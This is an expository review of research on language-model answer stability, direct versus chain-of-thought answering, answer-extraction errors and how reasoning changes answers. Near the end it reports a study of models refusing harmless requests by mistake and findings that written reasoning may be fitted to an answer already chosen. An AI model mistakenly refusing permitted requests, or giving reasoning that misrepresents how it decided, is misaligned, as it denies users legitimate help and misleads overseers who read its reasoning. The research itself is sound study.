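In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) asked models questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, ten times each. They counted an answer as stable if at least nine of the ten were identical, and repeated the test at three temperatures. The table gives percentages for three of the models they tested. "Stably wrong" is a share of all questions.

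| Model | Temperature | Stable | Stably wrong | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, stable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79 | 22 | 64.5 | 73 |
| | 0.7 | 62 | 12 | 63.4 | 80 |
| | 1.0 | 50 | 7 | 61.6 | 86 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 96 | 15 | 82.6 | 84 |
| | 0.7 | 91 | 12 | 82.5 | 87 |
| | 1.0 | 87 | 10 | 82.3 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98 | 18 | 80.5 | 81 |
| | 0.7 | 96 | 17 | 80.5 | 82 |
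| | 1.0 | 94 | 16 | 80.5 | 83 |

The medium-sized models were much more stable than the small ones. At temperature 0.3, the nine small models (two to eight billion parameters) were stable on an average of 69 percent of questions, and the three medium ones (50 to 80 billion) on 96 to 99 percent. At temperature 1.0, the average for the small models fell to 32 percent. Their accuracy fell much less, so the extra randomness mostly affected questions on which the model was already unsure.

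A higher temperature therefore makes stability a better sign of correctness on this benchmark. At temperature 1.0, Llama 3 8B Instruct gives stable answers on only half the questions, but 86 percent of those answers are correct. At temperature 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B is stable on 98 percent of questions and stable but wrong on 18 percent, so its stable answers are about as accurate as its answers overall. A system that referred only unstable answers to a clinician would miss nearly all of this model's errors.

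Answers to repeated questions also vary in medical triage. *ALLMTS* (2026) had a language model without web search rate the urgency of 50 patient scenarios ten times each. The model was right every time on 28 scenarios, wrong every time on 12, and right only some of the time on the other 10.

The nine-of-ten rule is less strict than Pinhanez and colleagues suggest. They describe it as equivalent to a 99 percent chance of giving the same answer on each run, but less stable answers often pass too. If the true probability of an answer is *a*, the chance of getting it at least nine times in ten is *a*¹⁰ + 10*a*⁹(1 − *a*). This is about 99.6 percent for *a* = 0.99, 74 percent for *a* = 0.9 and 38 percent for *a* = 0.8.

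A pass on one question is weak evidence that the model's answer is fixed. At *a* = 0.9, two runs disagree almost one time in five. To show with 95 percent confidence that *a* is at least 0.99, an experimenter would need 299 identical answers in a row. The rule is more informative over a whole benchmark. If Llama 3.3 70B had a 90 percent chance of repeating its answer on every question, only about 74 percent of the questions would pass. In fact 98 percent passed, so most of its answers are much more stable than that.

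A stability measure that allows one odd answer per question can also hide a failed run. Mixtral 8x7B was stable on 99 percent of questions at temperature 0.3, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points between runs, compared with 0.1 points for the other two medium models. One or two of its ten runs probably went badly wrong.

The medical test, on 1,273 MedQA questions, included only small models, so the medium models' high stability may not extend to medicine. MedLlama3, an eight-billion-parameter model with medical training, was stable on 96 percent of the questions at temperature 0.3 and answered 75 percent of those correctly. BioMistral-7B was stable on 75 percent but answered only 34 percent of those correctly. Raising the temperature did not generally make stable answers more accurate on MedQA, and the accuracy of BioMistral's stable answers fell to 20 percent.

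Exam questions may also make models look more stable than they are on matters of judgement. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations to rate healthcare scenarios on five- and seven-point scales, ten times each. Depending on the question, the typical model gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 percent of runs, below the 90 percent the IBM rule requires.

### Repeated diagnoses in free text

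Doctors rarely choose a diagnosis from four options, and free-text answers are harder to compare than multiple-choice ones. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes two definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement between runs under identical conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions, here five CoT prompts that ask for different styles of diagnostic reasoning.

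One study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 1B on 518 US medical licensing-exam questions from MedQA, without the answer options, and on 90 rare-disease cases from patients whom specialists had struggled to diagnose. Each model answered each case 100 times with each prompt at temperature 0.5, giving 912,000 responses in total.

The framework scores both properties in two ways. The semantic score represents each response's meaning as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The internal score uses entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens and zero when it puts all of it on one. For repeatability, the internal score is 1 − *H* / log₂*k*, where *H* is the average entropy per token and *k* = 30 is the number of likely tokens considered.

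Neither score directly measures whether the diagnosis stayed the same. Two responses can describe the same patient in similar words and end with different diagnoses. The internal score can also be high when the diagnosis varies. If a model is certain of every token in a 200-token response except one, where it is evenly split between two diagnoses, its average entropy is 1/200 of a bit and its internal repeatability is 0.999.

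The scores varied less between prompts on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that complex cases allow less variation in responses, or that the models fall back on generic reasoning because these private records were not in their training data. The length and detail of the records could also explain the difference. Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest model, had the highest semantic reproducibility, as one would expect from a model that writes much the same text whatever the prompt.

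GPT-4's responses to the exam questions were generally no more repeatable when its diagnosis was correct. The exception was the intuitive-reasoning prompt, where correct diagnoses had higher internal repeatability (*P* < 0.001). However, physicians had judged whether the diagnoses were correct by reviewing GPT-4's responses for an earlier study. The response they graded may have named a different diagnosis from most of the 100 new ones, which could hide a link between repeatability and accuracy.

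## What counts as a direct answer, and how the choice is read from the output

Researchers obtain direct answers in at least four ways, although comparisons of direct and CoT answering usually treat each as a single condition. They can stop the response after one token, as Guo and colleagues do in CLEAR, or instruct the model to give only its answer. They can also switch off its thinking mode, a setting in which many recent models write out reasoning before they reply, or use log-probability scoring without generating any text.

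The choice of direct method matters a great deal for the smaller MedGemma model. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured its direct-answer accuracy in three ways on the same 4,183 questions. Its chain-of-thought (CoT) accuracy was 41.9 percent.

| How the direct answer was obtained | Accuracy (%) | Apparent effect of CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only, with no instruction | 43.0 | −1.1 |
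| Instruction to answer with just the letter | 47.6 | −5.7 |
| Log-probability scoring | 51.8 | −9.9 |

The paper's headline loss of 5.7 points uses the middle row. Against the bare question, CoT would look almost harmless.

### Models that reason when told not to

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested whether models stop reasoning when asked to. They separate the final answer from the visible text before it and apply three measures. The empty-thinking rate is the share of responses that contain a readable answer and nothing else. Question–pre-answer relevance scores how closely the text before the answer relates to the question, with 0 for no text. Text that only restates the question can score high, so the third measure, the explicit inference rate, counts only responses with a reasoning step, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judges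 whether a response contains such a step, without seeing the final answer or the model's name. On 600 responses, its judgements matched those of five human annotators 98.8 percent of the time on average.

The researchers compared six settings:

| Setting | Thinking mode | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on | On | Nothing |
| Think-off | Off | Nothing |
| CoT | Off | "Think step by step." |
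| Soft | Off | Permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation |
| Strict | Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefix | Off | An opening for the response: "The answer is", followed by an unfinished answer box |

The first five settings were tested on three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's lowest thinking setting is "minimal" rather than off. The prefix setting covered only the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek. The questions were Boolean (yes or no), multiple-choice (from MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) or open-ended maths. The table gives percentages, and its accuracy columns average the four models tested with the prefix.

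| Question type | Visible reasoning, Think-off | Visible reasoning, Strict | Accuracy, Think-off | Accuracy, Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 5.2 | 0.1 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple-choice | 45.6 | 5.4 | 77.7 | 59.9 |
| Open-ended | 99.7 | 62.0 | 83.8 | 32.8 |

With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9 percent of open-ended responses. On MMLU it did so for 55 to 84 percent of questions, depending on the subject area. The pooled multiple-choice figure of 45.6 percent mostly reflects the two smaller Qwen3 models because they answered many more questions than the others.

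The format of a question also affects how often a model reasons visibly. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in different formats, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly on 87 percent of them as multiple-choice questions, 37 percent as yes-or-no questions and 90 percent as open questions. Its behaviour also varied by subject. With thinking off, it gave a bare answer to 95 percent of MMLU's professional-medicine questions and 67 percent of its college-medicine questions, but to none in high-school mathematics. Turning off the thinking mode may therefore come closer to true direct answering in medicine than in maths.

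The strict instruction hardly changed accuracy on Boolean questions. On open-ended questions, it lowered accuracy by an average of about 15 points across the five models whose thinking mode switches off fully. Of these, GPT-5.4 complied almost every time and lost 23 points on one maths set and 29 on the other, while Qwen3-235B reasoned anyway in 99 percent of its responses and its accuracy changed by less than two points on either set. On multiple-choice questions, the five models' accuracy changes ranged from +0.1 to −4.6 points on MMLU and from −1.6 to −11.3 points on MMLU-Pro.

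Comparing direct answering with CoT may therefore mean comparing less reasoning with more. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 68.6 percent with CoT, 69.1 percent with thinking off and 57.8 percent under the strict instruction. Depending on which of the last two conditions counts as direct, CoT either lowers the score by half a point or raises it by nearly 11. With thinking off, the model still reasoned visibly in 37 percent of its multiple-choice responses, so the half-point difference does not show that reasoning is useless. For the same reason, some answer flips between CoT and thinking off would be between two responses that both contain written reasoning.

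Even a bare answer shows only that the model wrote down no reasoning. The model can still do relevant computation internally, so Lei and colleagues limit their claims to visible text.

The prefix setting forces the model to answer first, but some models then reason and give a different answer. Asked whether a certain crab could stretch out fully on a king-sized mattress, Qwen3-235B answered yes, compared the sizes, and corrected its answer to no. The scoring counts only the first answer. A later boxed answer differed from the first in 17 percent of open-ended responses but only 1 percent of multiple-choice ones.

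### When log-probabilities give a misleading answer

Log-probability scoring prevents the model from writing out its reasoning, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that OpenAI supplied these for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, while they were unavailable for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several reasoning models.

On MedGemma, this method beat generated direct answers by 4.2 points. It also chose each letter about as often as that letter was correct, whereas the generated answers were skewed towards A. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model encodes more knowledge than its text shows.

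The gap is puzzling because they generated the direct answers at temperature 0. If a response starts with an option letter, that letter is also the most probable one, so both methods should pick it. The gap must come from responses that started with something else, from misread answers, or from different prompts. Only 1.4 percent of the direct answers were unreadable, so unreadable answers explain at most 1.4 of the 4.2 points.

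The paper gives poor evidence for its stronger claim, that the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma has knowledge its generated answers don't show. It compares the model's score of 64.5 percent with log-probability scoring on 1,000 MedMCQA questions to its score of 38.2 percent with generated answers on PubMedQA. The 26-point difference may therefore come from the different questions as well as from the different ways of reading an answer.

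Log-probability scoring also returns a choice when the model was about to write something other than one of the scored options. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on the letter A and about five trillionths on the five numbers combined. The scoring method rescales the numbers' probabilities to add up to 1, so the result looks like an ordinary forecast.

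Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those it got wrong. Their AUC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.49. When the researchers began the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62, modestly better than chance.

They propose a simple warning sign, the option mass:

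μ = Σ *p*(*t*), summed over the different first tokens *t* of the permitted answers

If μ is below 0.5, the model will more likely than not begin with something other than a permitted answer. The scorer has to look up the tokens that would actually come next. "A" with a space before it is often a different token from "A" without one, and a scorer that looks up the wrong version can find almost no probability on it. If two options begin with the same token, the first token doesn't show which one the model chose, even if μ is high.

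A high option mass, meaning a high total first-token probability on the option letters, doesn't guarantee that the first token is the model's choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a response that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches an option letter but is actually the English article. The paper addresses this by supplying the opening words of the response, so that the next token has to be the choice.

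### Finding the answer in written text

A CoT response often contains several option letters, so software has to find the final choice, and most studies use pattern matching to do this. *ABCD* (2026) describes the standard code for MMLU-Pro, which first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter and, if other attempts also fail, takes the last standalone letter from A to J. *ABCD* uses similar rules. The first of its rules worked on over 95 percent of responses from most models but only 70 to 80 percent from two DeepSeek models, largely because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

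Pattern matching can also find an answer and still score it incorrectly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and compared pattern matching with the verdicts of a language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5 percent of the time. Pattern matching underestimated Qwen3-32B's multiple-choice accuracy by 23.8 points. Only 0.5 points of that error came from responses with no recognisable answer. The rest came from responses where the software extracted something but failed to match it to the correct option. For Gemma 3 27B the total error was 0.1 points, so comparing these two models by pattern matching would have measured formatting as much as ability.

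Forcing the format can itself cause failures. In the prefix test by Lei and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 43 percent on multiple-choice questions. About 46 percent of its answer boxes were empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable, and all of these were scored as wrong. It answered about 81 percent of the remaining questions correctly.

Some malformed answers are real mistakes. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) asked models to read short German diagnoses and code the tumour's location in the ICD-O classification. Qwen3-32B gave malformed codes 22 percent of the time without thinking and 18 percent with it. After further training on public coding catalogues, the rate was 0.42 percent. Before that training, the rates without thinking were 9 percent for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 percent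 for Qwen3-14B, so larger models did not reliably produce fewer malformed codes.

Across the models in this study, most malformed location codes were either tissue-type codes or invented codes, so a better pattern for reading the output could not have recovered a valid location code from them. Others may have been formatting failures, because a limit of 20 tokens could cut off a wordy reply before the code. The small difference between runs with and without thinking is weak evidence, because the thinking runs covered only a tenth of the test data and used a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.

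How a study counts malformed answers can change its conclusions. Lenz and colleagues calculate accuracy only among valid codes, and by that measure training raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 20.3 to 26.1 percent. If malformed codes count as wrong, accuracy rose from 15.8 to 25.9 percent, a gain of 10.1 percentage points instead of 5.8. *ABCD* replaces a missing answer with a random guess.

### How much of MedGemma's CoT loss is misreading?

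Sadanandan and Behzadan limited every response to 256 tokens, used a pattern to extract the first valid token as the answer, and marked unreadable responses wrong. They report that 2.1 percent of CoT responses and 1.4 percent of direct responses were unreadable, and argue that this 0.7-point difference cannot explain a 5.7-point loss.

They are correct about unreadable responses. Even if every unreadable CoT response had contained the right answer and no unreadable direct response had, the loss would still be 3.6 points. But they also say that CoT being harder to parse makes their finding more conservative, which is backwards, because marking unreadable CoT answers wrong makes CoT look worse than it is.

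Responses that the pattern misread are a more serious problem, because they don't appear in those percentages. In one of the paper's examples, a baby has white patches in the mouth and the right answer is D, candidiasis (thrush). The CoT response begins with "A) Tuberculosis", which it describes as rare in children, then moves on to B and is cut off at the 256-token limit. The paper records the model's choice as A, but more likely the model had not yet chosen and the pattern picked up the first letter in the text. A rule that took the last letter would have returned whichever option the model was discussing at the cutoff.

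The paper reports the recorded choice for two other CoT failures, on gout treatment and the longest cranial nerve. The choice is again A in both, and the quoted reasoning stops before reaching a conclusion.

The overall figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. MedGemma chose A more often with CoT than without it (52.3 against 45.9 percent), although A is correct only 32.2 percent of the time. If CoT was as accurate as direct answering, and the pattern turned a share *x* of responses into A regardless of their content, those responses would be right 32.2 percent of the time instead of 47.6. Measured accuracy would then fall by 15.4*x* points. If the model's true rate of choosing A was the same in both modes, *x* is about 12 percent and the loss about 1.8 points. If its true CoT choices were as balanced as its log-probability choices, *x* is about 30 percent and the loss about 4.6 points.

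Misreading could explain most of the 5.7 points, or none of them if MedGemma does choose A more often after reasoning. The paper does not report how many responses reached the limit. Misreading could also have affected its counts of answers that CoT changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so those counts are uncertain until someone rereads the outputs.

### Telling a changed answer from a misread one

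Unreadable answers can have only a limited effect on the measured flip rate. Let *f* be the share of all questions whose answers are readable in both modes but differ, and *u* the share with an unreadable answer in at least one mode. If the readable answers are read correctly, the true flip rate lies between *f* and *f* + *u*. For MedGemma, *u* is at most 3.5 percent.

Finding misread answers requires someone to read the responses. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 responses, which found that the software extracted an answer 98.7 percent of the time and had a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent. For *GEMS* (2026), reviewers inspected every response a script had marked wrong and sorted them into extraction bugs, truncated responses and real errors. This catches right answers the script missed, but not wrong answers it accepted. A study of flips needs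 a manual check of a sample from both modes, including answers marked right and pairs that appear to agree.

Another language model can extract the answers. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses one that was 95 to 99 percent accurate in a human check, and corrects its results statistically for the remaining errors. Such a correction matters when flips are rare. If software misreads 2 percent of answers in each mode independently, it can create false flips on up to 4 percent of questions, which is more than the 3.6 percent flip rate that Ok and colleagues found for GPT-6.1 Sol when they reordered the options.

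An experimenter can test for truncation by raising the token limit and seeing whether the flip rate falls. When a limit is unavoidable, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes how to get an explicit answer by stopping the reasoning at a set length and adding "Final answer:" for the model to complete. This left almost no unreadable answers in most of the paper's tests. The main exception was one eight-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems with 128 to 512 tokens of reasoning. The answer is still based on unfinished reasoning, so a flip under this method may disappear when the model has enough tokens to finish.

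For direct answers, the experimenter can compare the generated letter with the option letter that has the highest log-probability under exactly the same prompt at temperature 0. If the response begins with an option letter, the two should match, except in rare near-ties where rounding can change the result. Any other mismatch means that the software parsed the response incorrectly or looked up the wrong tokens.

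## How reasoning before answering changes the choice

A genuine flip between direct and CoT answers does not show when the choice changed during the reasoning, or whether the written reasoning caused the change.

### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use a method they call forced answer completion to look for when a model's answer changes. The model writes its full reasoning, which the researchers split into *n* sentences. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence, add the marker that normally ends the model's thinking and the opening words of an answer, and record the option with the highest probability. The recorded answers form a trajectory, where *A*₀ is the answer with no reasoning, *A*₁ the answer after one sentence, and *A*ₙ the answer after the last.

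A switch is any point where *A*ᵢ ≠ *A*ᵢ₊₁. A transient flip is a change that lasts at most three sentences before the earlier answer returns. Suppose the chlamydia question produces this trajectory, with A for chlamydia and D for syphilis:

| Sentences of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | D | D | A | D | D | D | D | A | A | A |

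The trajectory has three switches, at sentences 2, 3 and 7, and one transient flip, at sentence 2. The answer does not change in the last two sentences.

Datta and colleagues also smooth each trajectory to filter out transient flips. They accept a new answer only after it has appeared several times in a row. If the rule requires three appearances, the smoothed version of this example switches once, at sentence 9. The rule can also discard a real change. If the model had settled on chlamydia only at sentence 8, the smoothed trajectory would have ended on syphilis.

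The table gives the percentage of trajectories without a switch. The last column covers five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, smoothed | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 67.0 | 50.3–67.9 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4 | 23.5 | 8.0–31.2 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 63.0 | 53.5–88.4 |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7 | 98.8 | 87.3–99.0 |

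The paper reports that answers changed in only 32 percent of Qwen3-4B's queries overall. A simple average of the four tasks gives 43 percent, or 37 percent after smoothing, so the overall figure probably gives some tasks more weight. It also combines tool choices, which almost never changed, with maths answers, which usually did. On multiple-choice questions, 41 percent of Qwen3-4B's trajectories had at least one switch. The flip rate between *A*₀ and *A*ₙ can't be higher than that and is probably lower, because an answer can change and then change back.

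These results don't quite establish that the models "decide early". A model that guesses at *A*₀ will sometimes match its final answer by luck. Even when the match isn't luck, the later reasoning may have tested and confirmed the answer.

### How early answers settle, including wrong ones

Newer models also tend to reach their final answer well before they stop reasoning. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer after every 2,048 tokens of thinking and counted the answer as settled once every forced answer from that point on matched the final one. The answer settled before the end of the thinking in 88 percent of responses to a set of hard problems and 83 percent of responses to a broader set. In half of all responses, it settled within the first 36 percent of the thinking.

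When the final answer was wrong, 59 percent of the thinking came after that answer had settled, compared with about two-thirds when it was correct. The model often kept checking a wrong answer without changing it. Explicit statements such as "the answer is" appeared much later than the point where the forced answers settled, so someone reading the reasoning would usually think the model decided later than it did.

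*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that choose actions. They typically settled on an action around the middle of their reasoning, after switching preference 6.0 times on average. Words that named the chosen direction as an answer appeared 29 times before that point and 1,751 times after it.

It is much harder to recognise a settled answer while the model is still reasoning, because many early answers that look stable later change. When Lorup stopped Qwen3.5-9B as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on the hard problems and 2.4 on the broader set. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens in five models came after the final answer first appeared. But when they applied an existing rule that stops once consecutive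 trial answers agree, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 72.7 to 35.9 percent.

Some decisions also form late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe did little better than a text-only classifier (an AUC of at most 0.68 against 0.63), but at the end its AUC was 0.976. The paper warns that activations at the end may contain information copied from the reasoning just written, so the jump may partly reflect the model's own text.

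### When reasoning corrects an answer and when it spoils one

More reasoning helps if the answer it leads to is more likely to be right than the answer available now. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that a forecast of whether the final answer will be right is therefore not enough to decide whether to stop. Suppose two unfinished responses each have a 50 percent chance of ending correctly. If the first has a 75 percent chance of being right when stopped now and the second has a 25 percent chance, the first should stop and the second should continue.

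DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, was tested on maths problems to measure how often further reasoning loses a correct answer. The model continued four times from each of 379 points at which a forced answer was correct, chosen without looking at how the original response ended. It lost the correct answer in 3.6 percent of continuations. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept it.

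The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Twelve of the 379 original responses ended with a wrong answer. When the model continued again from the same points in those twelve, it kept the correct answer only 48 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the rest. Something about these problems repeatedly led the model to change its correct answer, so the errors were not due to sampling chance alone.

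This experiment could only find losses, because it started from correct answers. To measure gains as well, Zhou and colleagues compared the same responses at successive lengths. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, responses still in progress gained 8.5 points in accuracy. Yet accuracy as usually plotted against length fell 8.3 points over the same range, because responses that finished early were more often correct and were no longer counted in the average. If three of four responses are correct and two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the remaining two is 50 percent instead of 75, although no answer has changed. Such a falling curve is therefore poor evidence that long reasoning makes answers worse.

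The same researchers inserted a misleading sentence into the reasoning at 90 points where the model had a correct answer. The sentence said there was an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced right after it were correct only 32 percent of the time. When the model continued reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 94 percent of the time, about as often as without the insertion. A forced answer can thus depend heavily on the last sentence, and a switch in a trajectory may be a poor predictor of the final answer.

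Models with a thinking mode seem to be better at reaching the right answer despite a detected failure in their reasoning. On reasoning-heavy benchmarks, they did so 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models, according to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026).

Early reasoning can also shift a close choice toward the wrong answer. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, examined questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong after CoT. Before any reasoning, the correct option scored slightly higher on average than the eventual wrong choice (0.285 versus 0.268). A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led by a similar margin, and it stayed ahead. In about a third of the errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and remained so until the end. Because the study selected only answers that ended wrong, some movement away from the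 correct option was bound to appear. The result describes how these errors formed and doesn't measure how often CoT causes errors.

### The MedGemma failures

Sadanandan and Behzadan looked for patterns in 200 of the 750 cases where CoT turned MedGemma's right answer into a wrong one. The categories can overlap:

| Pattern in the response | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Longer than 500 characters | 90.7 |
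| Right concept, wrongly applied | 34.5 |
| Rejected the correct option for a distractor | 28.0 |
| Contradicted itself | 25.6 |
| Made a simple question too complicated | 18.5 |
| Stated a wrong conclusion with confidence | 11.1 |

The paper treats length as the main problem, but almost any CoT response would exceed 500 characters, which is less than 100 words. The paper gives no matching figure for the 512 questions on which CoT helped. The 25.6 percent figure also can't come from a sample of 200, since 51 cases would be 25.5 percent and 52 would be 26. It does match 192 of the full 750, so the table may combine two samples.

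In a question about organophosphate poisoning, MedGemma's reasoning identified the poisoning and atropine as its antidote, but the recorded choice was neostigmine, which blocks the same enzyme as the poison and would make the patient worse. The paper describes this response without quoting it, so a reader can't tell whether the model's choice contradicted its reasoning or the software misread an unfinished answer.

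Even if the recorded choices are right, several explanations are possible. One is that the model overthinks questions that need only recall. When asked for the longest cranial nerve, MedGemma first correctly identified the vagus nerve, then brought up the total length of the trigeminal nerve's branches. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that medical training had given the model reliable habits of judgement, which step-by-step reasoning overrode.

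Another possible explanation is that small errors compound. If each of ten steps is correct 97 percent of the time and the model never corrects itself, the whole chain is correct only 74 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues' results are evidence against this as a general explanation, because correct answers usually survived further reasoning. Lorup's results support it weakly. When two responses to the same hard problem gave different answers and only one was right, the shorter one was right 60 percent of the time, but a model may also write more because it is already struggling.

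An unfamiliar format could also cause errors. MedGemma's losses occurred on short exam questions, so they are unlikely to be the result of the model having seen few long case reports with worked reasoning. The response format may matter more. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 15.4-point loss by Meditron-7B, another medical model, to the CoT template disrupting its answers.

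Forcing the model to answer at several points in its reasoning could help separate these explanations. If the model overthinks, the forced answer should be right early and change when an irrelevant consideration appears. If errors compound, the answer should change after a false step. If the software misread the response, the forced answer should still be right at the end.

### Gains and losses from CoT since 2022

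CoT prompting dates from 2022 and became popular because it improved results on mathematical and logical problems. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found large gains mainly in maths and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, direct and CoT answers were almost equally accurate unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. These results suggest that CoT helps little on questions that ask for a remembered medical fact.

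According to Sadanandan and Behzadan's summary, Meincke and colleagues argued in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* that newer models gain less from being told to reason before answering, and sometimes do worse. One likely reason is that newer models often reason without being told to.

Such unprompted reasoning probably also affected a comparison by Min and colleagues. When they told Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to skip its reasoning, its score on a 2025 maths competition fell from 83.3 to 50.0 percent, but its GPQA-Diamond score rose slightly, from 72.7 to 73.7. These scores are weak evidence that reasoning helps mainly in maths, because the model's GPQA responses became about 12 percent longer under the instruction, so it had probably reasoned anyway. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 87 percent fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond under the same instruction, and its score fell from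 49.0 to 28.3 percent. Reasoning can therefore matter outside maths, at least on hard science questions.

The evidence in medicine is mixed. Xu and colleagues tested nine open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that CoT changed their scores by a median of −0.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 12.1 points and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 10.7, while three of the more accurate models changed by no more than one point. But in CLEAR, Guo and colleagues found that most of the 17 models improved with CoT.

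Thinking before answering still helps more recent models on some tasks, hurts them on others and sometimes has no effect. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters in a text. Gemma 4 31B did equally well with thinking on or off on four tasks that it had nearly mastered, and Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt contained one worked example. On factual questions, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that thinking corrected some wrong answers but overturned some right ones, which the paper calls thinking-induced hallucination. Allowing longer responses helped on Lorup's hard problems, where Qwen3.5-9B solved 32 more of 1,276 when responses that had hit a 32,000-token limit could continue to 80,000.

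### Decisions to refuse a request

Reasoning might also change whether a model refuses or complies with a request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that models sometimes refuse by mistake. They generated 32 responses to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, labeled each response with four classifiers, and took the majority label for each request. Depending on the model and the type of request, 70 to 97 percent of requests had the same label with thinking on and off.

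The changes did not make any of the four models better overall. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Majority labels can hide smaller shifts, such as a drop in refusals from 90 to 60 percent, but Ri and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they counted those shifts. Some of the changed labels may be noise.

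Whether the model would refuse was often predictable before it had written any reasoning. A probe on the activations at the first thinking token predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The researchers also kept only the first 20 percent of the reasoning and sampled eight final responses from each shortened version. These responses mostly agreed on whether to refuse. Disagreement averaged below 0.2, measured as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals. This measure is 1 for an even split and 0.19 for a split of 95 to 5.

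Many requests are clear-cut, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge, so an early decision isn't necessarily careless. These figures also don't apply to all questions. For example, Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer at least once on 81 percent of the numeric problems in the study by Datta and colleagues.

### Reasoning that changes an answer and reasoning written to fit it

A model may work out its answer while writing its reasoning, or it may already favour an answer and write reasoning that leads to it. The finished response can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to intervene or compare several responses to tell which happened.

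Comparing reasoning texts is the least direct approach. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models documents that contradicted known facts and collected 71 pairs of responses in which a model reached opposite conclusions about the same question. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same conclusion and 0.140 for unrelated pairs. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same three facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki in both responses, but accepted the claim that he was a politician in one response and rejected it in the other. This suggests that much of the reasoning text does not depend on the conclusion. It can't show that the reasoning had no influence, because a single sentence may determine the conclusion and barely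 affect the similarity score.

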